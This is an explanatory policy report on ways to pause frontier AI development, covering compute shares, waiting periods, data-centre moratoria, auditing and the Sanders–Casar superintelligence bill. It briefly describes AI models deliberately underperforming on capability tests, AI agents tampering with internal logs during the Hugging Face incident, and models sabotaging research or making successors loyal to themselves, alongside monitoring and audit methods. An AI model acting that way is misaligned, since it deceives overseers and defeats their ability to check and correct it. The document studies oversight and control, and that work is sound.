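| All compute serves customers | Use of a company's chips for anything else | What each group of chips is running, and for whom | Selling access to existing models | Companies store up training data for later |
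| Minimum shares (70% customers, 25% published safety research) | The share left for other work (5%) | The same, plus the published code and results | A small amount of capabilities research | Safety research that also improves capabilities |
| Cap on research compute | All compute spent on improving capabilities | Every experiment, training run and research agent | Serving customers; safety research | Research under another label |
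| Waiting period (9 months, or 60 to 90 days) | Age of the models that help with AI research | When training ended and what each newer model is doing | Training and selling new models | Research that passes for product work |
| Limit on chips or data centres | Supply of new hardware | Factories, shipments and building sites | Any use of existing chips | More efficient use of old chips; hardware abroad |

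### Counting the operations in a training run

Training compute is fairly easy to estimate. For the usual kind of language model, it is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of *tokens*, the word fragments in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁵ operations.

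An inspector can check that figure against the hardware. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Together they perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. If electricity records show that the chips ran at full capacity for three months, the developer has to explain what the chips were used for during the other two months.

This kind of ceiling made most sense before OpenAI's o1, when companies improved their models mainly by enlarging the pretraining run. It excludes the compute a model uses while answering. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations for every token it writes. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, five billion answers take 10²⁵ operations, as many as its training took. A company that runs many agents on its own research could use that much compute without training any model.

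A loosely written law on training could miss some of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts at each task before the algorithm adjusts any weights. If the law counts only the compute for the adjustments, a company can leave out what it spent on the attempts and on generating training data with an older model. A careful drafter would count all the compute that went into the finished model, including that of any earlier model the company started from.

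Even this definition applies to only one model at a time. Newer proposals mostly limit something else, such as how a company divides all its compute, or how old a model must be before it can help with research. The AI Futures Project would also have the government test models' capabilities and tighten the limits if those capabilities improve too fast. It suggests measuring them with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale, and keeping some of the tests private.

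A company could respond by training its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could usually catch this. They could fine-tune a model on AI research tasks, which tends to bring out hidden abilities, and use AI to search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to underperform. A pause that forbids all fine-tuning would therefore need an exception for auditors.

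### Sending all the compute to customers

The simplest pause on the AI Futures Project's list would require companies to use their compute only for outside customers. They could run finished models to answer customers' requests (*inference*) but would have to leave any spare chips idle. The group thinks the US government could impose this rule with almost no preparation, and sees it as a stopgap until the government has regulations that let training resume.

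A developer could get around the pause through its customers. An outside firm could pay to have the model write training data or attempt practice tasks, then sell the best results back to the developer. The developer could also save its customers' conversations and train on them later. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data, and not to train on customer data or anything else they save while serving customers.

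Other loopholes are harder to close. Companies could stockpile training data to use after the pause ends. Their engineers could keep finding ways to run models with less computation, so that the same chips could do more work. Customers might also use the models for AI research. If a customer is another frontier company, the rule covers its chips too, but a start-up too small for the law to cover could rent a frontier model and have it design training methods.

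A larger problem is that safety researchers would have the extra time Amodei wants for them but could not use the company's chips. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some compute for them, but inspectors would then have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research.

### Dividing compute between customers and research

The group's next design deals with that difficulty by making companies publish their safety research. In its main example, at least 70% of a company's compute must serve outside customers, and at least 25% must go to safety research that the company publishes or to independent safety nonprofits. The company may use the remaining 5% to improve its models.

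Publication reduces the need to judge what counts as safety research. If a company used the 25% to improve capabilities, it would pay for all the compute and share the results with every competitor. It would have little reason to cheat this way, and an auditor would mainly have to check that it had published the work.

But a company that has to publish everything may keep its best code and algorithms out of its safety experiments. Researchers would then study systems unlike the ones that matter. The group therefore suggests starting at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish code and results by default, apart from agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to approve further exceptions, and the auditors would make sure any advance in capabilities was still published.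 The government would raise the share towards 25% once the arrangement was producing useful safety work.

As an alternative, the group considers letting companies keep the research private. Auditors would confirm that it was about safety and estimate how much a company would gain from using any capabilities insights in its frontier models. This would protect more secrets, but auditors would have to make the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

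How much research the shares would permit depends on how much safety work spills over into capabilities. The group assumed in its modelling that the spillover was worth another 5% of compute, so a company would advance as if it had 10% for capabilities research. If the spillover were worth 10%, the company would advance as if it had 15%, one and a half times as much.

A percentage limit also lets research grow with the company. If a company doubles its computing power every year, 5% of its computing power after three years equals 40% of what it had at the start. An absolute cap would prevent this growth, but legislators would have to choose a number and defend it against every company that wanted a higher one. The law should specify how to measure a share. If it counts chips without accounting for their speed, a company can use its old ones to serve customers and save the newest for research.

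A direct cap on research compute is harder to enforce than a minimum share of compute for customers, though the two seem equivalent. To check a minimum share, an auditor can ask the company to show what it sold, and the customers have their own records. To check a cap, the auditor has to find all the research, including any that the company has labelled as product development. The AI Futures Project notes that a minimum share for customers would be enough by itself to slow frontier development, so a drafter who wants a cap can get most of its effect by requiring a minimum share instead.

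### Making companies wait before using a new model

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested a waiting period of nine months, compared with Amodei's 60 to 90 days. A model that finished training on 1 January could not help with AI research until 1 October under the nine-month rule, but could start in March or at the beginning of April under Amodei's.

The company could still train a larger model at any time, using its human researchers and older AI systems, and sell it immediately. The public would then usually get a model before the company used it to speed up its own research, the reverse of what often happens now. Delaying the use of new models in AI research would also postpone when a model could sabotage that research or try to make its successor loyal to itself.

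The rule has the greatest effect when AI is improving fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then far behind a new one. If models improve slowly, the old model is nearly as useful and the company loses little. The AI Futures Project thinks this could win over people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, since they would expect companies to lose almost nothing under the rule.

A drafter has to decide when a model counts as finished, because companies keep updating their models after release. If updates do not restart the nine-month waiting period, a company can register an early version, keep improving it during the wait and then use what is close to a new model for research. But if every update restarts the period, a company that fine-tunes a model to fix a security flaw cannot use it for research for another nine months, which gives the company a reason to leave the flaw unfixed.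 One solution would be to let auditors approve small safety fixes without restarting the waiting period.

Deciding what counts as AI research is harder. An agent that makes a company's customer software run faster may be writing code that the company will also use to train AI models. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. It also suggests combining the waiting period with a published-safety share. Safety researchers could then work only within that share, and auditors would not have to classify their projects one by one.

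Other versions would bar companies from using models above a certain capability score for AI research, or from using any AI for it. A complete ban would be simpler to describe but very disruptive. Anthropic's engineers, who now have Claude write most of their code, would have to write it themselves again.

### Limiting chips and data centres

A government could also limit the supply of computing power and leave companies to decide how to use it. The AI Futures Project mentions this only briefly and names a possible tool, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. Krueger's treaty to dismantle the chip supply chain is the most drastic version.

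A milder proposal is already before the U.S. Senate (2026). In March, Sanders introduced a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from the dangers of AI. Inspectors could enforce this halt without entering a company's computer systems.

A moratorium on new data centers would not stop any training run at first. It would begin to limit training only when the blocked data centers would have opened. Until then, companies could train on the chips they had, rent more abroad and, unless the law also covered replacements, swap old chips for faster ones in existing buildings. A moratorium is therefore a poor way to stop a dangerous project that is already under way. It is more useful alongside a limit on how companies use their chips, because it would leave them with fewer idle chips to use when the pause ended.

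### Auditing the companies

All of these designs except limits on hardware need someone to check what happens inside the company. For rules within one country, the AI Futures Project thinks auditors with roughly the access of a trusted employee would be enough. If the penalties were harsh, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough without auditors.

Auditors' access could range from reading what a company publishes, to having it answer a fixed set of questions or run particular tests, to working inside the company full time, to measuring its computers directly. The most direct method is a network tap, which records the data passing between machines. Greater access makes cheating harder but exposes more trade secrets, and sometimes users' private conversations. Using AI systems as auditors might reduce this exposure, because the company could shut the system down and wipe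 its memory after it delivered its report.

Training on many chips at once produces heavy, regular network traffic as the chips exchange their adjustments to the weights. Serving customers produces less regular traffic that follows demand. An auditor could therefore detect a large pretraining run from the traffic alone. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect, because a model attempting practice tasks does much the same work as one serving customers. The auditor would have to find out who requested the model's answers and what the company did with them.

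Software could provide some of the evidence. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip, can certify which program it ran. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its computing without revealing the underlying data. The group expects a company could defeat these tools only by physically tampering with its own data centre, and considers such tampering unlikely.

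AI agents may also tamper with a company's internal logs, as OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face incident. An auditor who relies on those logs is therefore trusting both the company and its agents not to have altered them. This is a good reason to include some measurements that the agents cannot access, such as electricity use or data from a separate network tap.

The auditors could work for a government agency or for independent organisations that the government certifies, just as many governments certify the societies that inspect ships. Rival companies could also send representatives, who would be keen to find violations but might also want to learn secrets. The government would struggle to recruit and vet any of these people during a crisis. The AI Futures Project recommends rehearsing now, ideally by testing a 5% to 20% minimum for safety research, so that auditors and companies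 can settle the details before a crisis.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in detail

The Sanders–Casar bill combines a compute threshold with a list of forbidden abilities and a permanent ban. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on 23 September 2026 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Current employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions remain in committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, giving the sponsors a chance to revise the text.

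The House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune an advanced system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules.

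Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, but the line is low by current standards. If frontier models now take about 10²⁷ operations, as the critic in Hot Air wrote, the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exceed it about a hundredfold. Many weaker models would too. Anyone has been able to download Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model since 2024. It has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations by the formula above.

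The department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and let the energy secretary propose a different definition, but only with the approval of Congress, according to Congress Docket. Annual adjustment is quicker, but the secretary would face pressure to raise the threshold as frontier training runs grow, so that the law doesn't cover ordinary models, and to lower it as algorithms become more efficient, so that dangerous models don't fall below it. During a pause, frontier training runs should stop growing while researchers keep improving algorithms, so the case for lowering the threshold would be stronger. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after a little over four years a developer could match a 10²⁷-operation model with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

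Much work would remain legal under the pause alone. Companies could keep selling models they had already released, and researchers could train smaller systems, including specialised ones for medicine. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". Researchers could also test large models and examine their internal workings, since neither requires changing the weights. They could develop better training methods on small models and save those methods for later.

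However, some safety work would stop. Researchers often fine-tune a model to see whether they can remove a dangerous ability, or deliberately train one to deceive so that they can practise detecting it. On a large model, both would count as modification, as would fine-tuning a released model to fix a newly discovered weakness. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could order companies to modify dangerous systems or disconnect them from the internet, but an order to repair one system is a poor substitute for a general research exemption. A revised bill could let researchers fine-tune large models for safety if they published the results, as the AI Futures Project suggests for its safety share.

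A separate part of the bill could stop far more than the pause would. It forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, to modify its own functions, and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

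Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that current models already meet this description. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but its best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says that AI models can already hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". If a court agreed, a company could not possess such a model, although the pause would have let it keep selling that model to the public.

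The word "greatly" would also be hard to apply. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It is unclear whether a doubling would count as "greatly". The bill would be easier to apply if it specified a figure and a way to measure it, although companies and evaluators would still argue about how much of any speedup came from AI.

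Reason also points out that the bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and never defines it. Casar now wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement in the next Congress, but when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to this bill. The narrower bill would therefore need its own definition. A waiting period would avoid part of the problem, since an auditor can determine a model's age without deciding whether the model has "greatly" accelerated anything.

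The sponsors have already narrowed their definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition in the introduced bill includes only systems that exceed human performance across most domains or are capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This change makes the permanent ban less likely to cover current models, but it leaves the list of precursor traits as it was.

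Lifting the pause depends on the government's readiness, not on the safety of the models. An inspector could easily check whether the department had its staff and its rules. But the president would largely control both, and the Trump administration has rejected mandatory licensing of new models. An administration that opposed the law could hire quickly, issue weak rules and end the pause within months. Congress could also prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department, even if researchers had made AI safer. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it.

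Certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside the companies, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, and other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets, which the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". They compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

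Because recklessness is enough to convict, a prosecutor would not have to prove that an executive meant to break the law. This standard works well for the compute threshold, since a company that starts a very large training run almost certainly knows its size. It works much less well for the precursor list, because a developer may not discover what a model can do until after training, and experts may disagree even then. The penalties could also apply to people who are not doing frontier research. Someone who downloaded Meta's 2024 model and fine-tuned it during the pause would be modifying an advanced system, and could be charged if a prosecutor considered that reckless.

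## Measuring how much delay a pause buys

A law can set how long a pause lasts, but the *capability delay* it causes has to be estimated. This delay is how much later a given level of capability arrives because of the pause. It equals the length of the pause only if all progress stops on the first day and resumes at its old speed on the last. Usually the delay is shorter, sometimes much shorter.

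A complete halt sets an upper limit on how much a pause can delay AI progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. In six months, the horizon would double about 1.7 times (6 ÷ 3.6), growing by a factor of about 3.2. A six-month halt that froze the horizon at 27 hours would therefore prevent it from rising to about 86 hours in that period, or from just over three working days to more than two working weeks.

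This calculation extends a trend that could speed up or slow down. It leaves out unreleased models, which may already be ahead of the public ones, and any catching up after the pause. METR's tasks also mostly involve software, so an 86-hour horizon is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Most importantly, the calculation assumes that nothing improves during the six months, and no company's pause has come close to that.

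### What keeps going during a pause

Companies improve their models by using more chips, running experiments, finding better algorithms and having AI do more of the work. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. Experiments are mostly smaller training runs that test an idea before a company risks a large run on it. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips.

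AI has only recently begun to contribute to AI research, but its contribution is already large. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers and research nonprofit, OpenAI reports that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers do. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a passage in which METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration and rules out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

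Each kind of pause interrupts some of these inputs and leaves others alone.

| Pause | Chips | Experiments | Better algorithms | Work done by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay to one pretraining run | Keep arriving | Continue | Continue | Continues with existing models |
| Halt to reinforcement learning on the newest models | Keep arriving | Continue at smaller scale | Continue | Continues with models already in use |
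| All compute serves customers | Keep arriving | Stop | Continue, mostly untested | Stops inside the company |
| Cap on research compute | Keep arriving | Fewer | Slow down | Slows, because agents need chips |
| Waiting period | Keep arriving | Continue | Continue, with weaker AI help | Continues with older models |
| Moratorium on data centres | Stop arriving after a lag | Continue on existing chips | Continue | Continues on existing chips |

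Devoting all compute to customers is the closest to a complete halt. The top two rows show the two pauses that companies have made.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI's halt in the summer of 2026 consisted of several halts of different lengths. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of executing code fairly quickly, then examined the remaining workloads one by one. The two-week stop in reinforcement learning was in addition to these restrictions. On 18 August, the company was still holding back its largest planned run and many workloads for Astra, the upcoming model that it thought might be critically dangerous at hacking.

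The smaller training runs, other research, and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Engineers used the time to isolate workloads from one another and from the internet, and to attack their own research environment to find weaknesses. Safety and alignment workloads had priority in moving to the new environments. Engineers also extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

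OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how much later Astra's capabilities arrived because of the pause. 杨 reported in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that executives had no estimate of how long the new procedures would set them back. 80,000 Hours describes the hold on the largest run as lasting a few weeks. The hold itself delayed those capabilities by at most that long, because so much other research continued.

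The new monitoring may eventually delay research more than the halt. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored. On a fixed number of chips, monitoring then takes one sixth of the total, so in twelve weeks it uses as much compute as two weeks of complete idleness would have wasted. The overhead varies considerably between workloads, and OpenAI keeps adding chips, but a permanent overhead continues to slow research after a pause has ended.

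A hold on a model's release delays the frontier only if the company also stops using the model for its own research. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns.

### What Anthropic postponed

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

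Smaller-scale research and development continued. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic also held back full internal use of one advanced model to test it further. This may matter more than the article's brief mention suggests, because a model doesn't speed up researchers' work if they can't use it.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. Anthropic also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It began to assess major new algorithms before adopting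 them in training, checking whether they were safe and whether people could monitor the models that used them.

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the six-week delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company's stock market filing of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The commentary also objects that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. This is weak evidence against the delay, because those models were finished or nearly finished when Anthropic made its decision, and any effect would appear in later models.

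An auditor would have the same trouble with any pause. Measuring the delay means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the pause, which only the company's own plans record. A law meant to produce a particular delay should require companies to file their training schedules before the pause begins.

### How long the AI Futures Project thinks the delays are

The day after Amodei announced the postponement, Lifland (2026) published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, which estimates what the postponement and the proposed waiting periods would achieve. Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, and his figures come from the group's AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI research. The simulation tracks *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Research improves that efficiency, and it requires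 chips for experiments, people or AI systems to write code, and judgement about what to try. As models improve, they supply more of the coding and later more of the judgement, which speeds up work on the next model. To estimate a rule's effect, the group compares when AI reaches certain milestones with and without the rule.

One milestone is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research. A later milestone, which ends the takeoff period, is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

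Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period. If the company kept to it throughout takeoff, the median delay would be about two weeks for the research milestone and four weeks for the white-collar one. Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would delay the research milestone by about two months and the white-collar one by 3.5 to 5 months.

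The first figure, two to three days, is only 5% to 7% of six weeks, so Anthropic would have kept more than nine tenths of the progress it would otherwise have made. This is plausible because the run that starts in January will benefit from six more weeks of research than one started in November. Researchers will have spent that time improving its algorithms and data with the help of existing models, which reinforcement learning can also go on improving. Anthropic may also have more chips, about 20% more after six weeks if its supply grew as fast as the world's. The company mainly loses some weeks of the new model's help with research.

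On METR's trend, stopping all progress for six weeks would keep the horizon at 27 hours instead of letting it grow to about 35. A delay of two to three days would postpone 20 to 30 minutes of growth in task length.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement's effect. Amodei evidently thinks the effect is much larger. He called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale work would recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it, as the Russian magazine Profile reports in *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*. Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. The postponement could delay the next Claude's release by several weeks, which matters a great deal to a company with close rivals, but barely change the date at which AI can automate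 research. If Amodei meant capabilities in general, though, the two estimates conflict. Amodei can see Anthropic's internal data, which Lifland cannot, but he also has a reason to present the sacrifice as large.

Lifland's figure of two to three days also covers only the postponed run, not the effect of moving more than 100 people to safety work. If AI still depends on experienced researchers to choose its problems, moving some of the best of them off capabilities research could delay Anthropic more than starting the run late.

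A waiting period causes more delay than a single postponement because it affects one model after another. Its effect also grows as AI takes over the research and improves faster, so the white-collar milestone is delayed by nearly twice as much as the research milestone. The period between the two milestones lengthens by roughly two weeks under the 14-day rule and by roughly six weeks to three months under the legal minimum, as estimated by subtracting one median delay from the other.

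A short pause made early does not lengthen that period in the same way. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that stopping and restarting before a critical stage may not lengthen that stage and could even shorten it. A drafter should therefore ask for estimates of both how much later the dangerous stage begins and how much longer it lasts.

### How far to trust these estimates

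The figures for the legal waiting period assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. Congress is very unlikely to pass such a law by then, and Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, not small upgrades. Anthropic's 14-day trial similarly covers only models that advance the frontier. It also lets staff use those models immediately for safety and security work, and Anthropic decides what counts as such work.

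Lifland stresses that his medians for the legal minimum come from wide distributions. A median of two months means that the delay is longer in half of the simulated futures and shorter in the other half. Likewise, "3.5 to 5 months" gives the medians for waits of 60 and 90 days, not the full range of outcomes. The people who built the model also disagree about when takeoff begins. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its members' median dates for AI that fully automates software engineering ranged from 2027 to 2030. If 2030 is right, a waiting period that starts in 2027 will limit models for years before they are much help with research.

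The estimates are most useful for comparing rules. Only a very odd error could reverse the finding that a 60-day wait for every AI model achieves more than postponing a single training run, but the estimates could easily be wrong about whether a delay is two months or four.

### Whether a limit on compute also slows the search for better algorithms

How long a compute cap delays AI development depends mostly on how many chips researchers need to find better algorithms. If they need many, the cap slows algorithmic progress as well as training runs, but if they need few, algorithms keep improving and the cap loses its effect.

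*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) sets out the case in which ideas depend on chips. In this paper, a model's time horizon depends on its training compute and its algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that use compute. Economists often write this kind of relationship as

growth rate of A = c × E^λ ÷ A^β

where A is the efficiency of the algorithms, E is the compute spent on experiments, and c, λ and β are positive constants. Dividing by A^β means that further improvements become harder to find. For A to grow at a steady rate, E^λ and A^β must grow equally fast, so the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Halving the growth of compute, for both training and experiments, then halves the growth of the time horizon. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months.

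That result describes the long run, and a pause of a few months may not last long enough to reach it. In the same equation, freezing the supply of chips reduces the rate of discovery only gradually, as improvements become harder to find. Cutting the compute for experiments reduces it at once. If λ were 0.5, for example, a company that cut this compute to a tenth would improve its algorithms at about a third of the old rate. A short moratorium on new data centres should therefore cause much less delay than a short cap on research.

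Even a deep cut in chips delays a company only modestly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a company's chip supply grows fivefold a year, giving up half its chips returns it to the number it had about five months earlier, and giving up nine tenths returns it to the number it had 17 months earlier. The company also keeps every algorithm it has discovered since then.

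The paper on compute slowdowns calls its main assumption contestable and notes that the assumption rules out a *software-only singularity*, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. METR's findings about Anthropic count somewhat against the assumption, since progress accelerated without a matching acceleration in training compute. They don't refute it, because compute for experiments could have grown faster than compute for training. 80,000 Hours cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that matched the best American models in early 2025, reportedly with a fraction of the compute. That example shows how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, but it doesn't show that anyone could have found the savings without experiments.

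On the other side, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, relies on diminishing returns, as do the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the last. Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report has since made that argument out of date, although progress can double in speed without becoming self-sustaining.

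If Naam is right, a compute limit would slow algorithmic progress considerably, while a waiting period would buy less time than Lifland estimates. If AI can improve its own software with few extra chips, much of that progress would continue despite a compute limit, and a waiting period would be worth much more. A drafter who cannot tell which is true has good reason to use both rules.

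## Explaining how delay would lower the risk

A pause delays a dangerous capability but doesn't make it less dangerous. Suppose a model that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would have been ready in June, and a pause moves it to December. Anyone who wanted to misuse it in June can do the same in December. People are safer only if something else has changed by then. For example, companies that sell made-to-order DNA might have begun to check who is buying it, or researchers might have found a way to make the model reliably refuse to help with such requests. Anyone who proposes a pause should explain what will change and why it will be ready in time.

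Let r(C, S) be the danger when a capability C arrives, where S is all the protection that exists at that moment, including the model's own training, company security, vaccines and laws. A delay lowers the danger by

r(C, S on the original date) − r(C, S on the later date)

If S has not changed, the result is zero, however long the delay.

Supporters of a pause can argue that it would lower risk even if safety work went no faster. If that work continued while capabilities stood still, people would finish more of it before the dangerous model arrived. This argument holds for protection that builds up over time, such as stocks of masks. It is weaker if researchers learn how to protect people mainly by studying each new model, because a pause would then slow safety work as well as capabilities.

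### What the 2023 proposals offered

The Future of Life Institute did explain in 2023 how a pause would lower the risk, though little of what it proposed could be done in six months. The signatories of its letter wanted protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", and research to make existing models more accurate, robust and interpretable. Nobody knew how to write such protocols. In its answers to common questions, the institute said it mainly hoped that the racing companies would stop and agree on how to proceed more safely. It conceded that the laws and agencies it wanted would take longer than six months, but thought a pause could help build the political will for them.

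The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) gives the fullest explanation, arguing that AI moves faster than governments do and that a pause would let them catch up. It makes seven recommendations, including outside audits, strict liability for harm, national AI agencies and public money for safety research. Governments could have adopted all seven without a pause. One recommendation comes close to fully explaining how the risk would fall. It would give developers access to large amounts of compute only after a risk assessment that included a detailed plan for reducing the risks, though such a plan helps only if somebody knows how to reduce them.

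In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the signatories that spring why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know that it was safe to resume. He was spending a year at OpenAI, working on the theory of AI safety. He granted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted a complete shutdown, had consistent answers. In Yudkowsky's view, six months is far too short but better than nothing, and companies may resume only when researchers understand AI well enough to explain mathematically why it will do no harm.

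Aaronson also wrote that he found too many gaps in a causal story, but he meant the story of how training GPT-5 would kill everyone. A supporter of a pause needs to explain both how AI would cause catastrophe and how delay would make us safer. Evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't explain how delay would reduce the danger.

One signatory, an academic friend of Aaronson's who is sceptical of AI doom, did explain to him how a pause could help. The friend said that researchers had started papers on the safety problems of ChatGPT, only for GPT-4 to make the work obsolete a few months later. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into conferences. But the friend had a point, because if a thorough study takes eight months and a new model arrives every four, the findings always describe a model that companies have already replaced. This matters less if the faults of one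 model carry over to the next.

None of this was tested. Two months after the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) found no sign of even a slowdown.

Later that year the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a written debate about pausing AI among people who all thought AI was dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary by the writer Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Alexander thought the one real benefit of a pause was more time for alignment and social preparation, and that a simple pause would use that time poorly.

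The debaters had two better designs. The first, which Alexander calls a surgical pause, would start just before AI becomes dangerous, when safety researchers have the most advanced models to study. The second, a regulatory pause, which David Manheim defended, would last until a government agency exists that can examine frontier models. Each design ties the timing or length of the pause to a purpose, which partly answers Aaronson. The weakness of the surgical pause is that somebody has to recognise the right moment to start it.

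### What the 2026 statements add

The employee statement *Pacing the Frontier* calls for an option to gain time "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", but it doesn't explain how that work would be done. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed it without knowing what form the tools for pacing should take. Gold quotes Sam Altman as wanting time for society to "harden" around new capabilities, a goal that still needs a method.

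In September, Amodei addressed his own earlier question more directly, writing that the stakes were too high for pacing to be "an empty exercise". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he had in mind for the extra time: "operational excellence" (running the development process with fewer mistakes), alignment, testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. He also wanted the public to have time to decide how people should use the technology.

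It is now fairly clear what people would do with the time, but less clear why it would be enough. In his second essay, Amodei claimed that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz calls this the operational excellence theory of alignment and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

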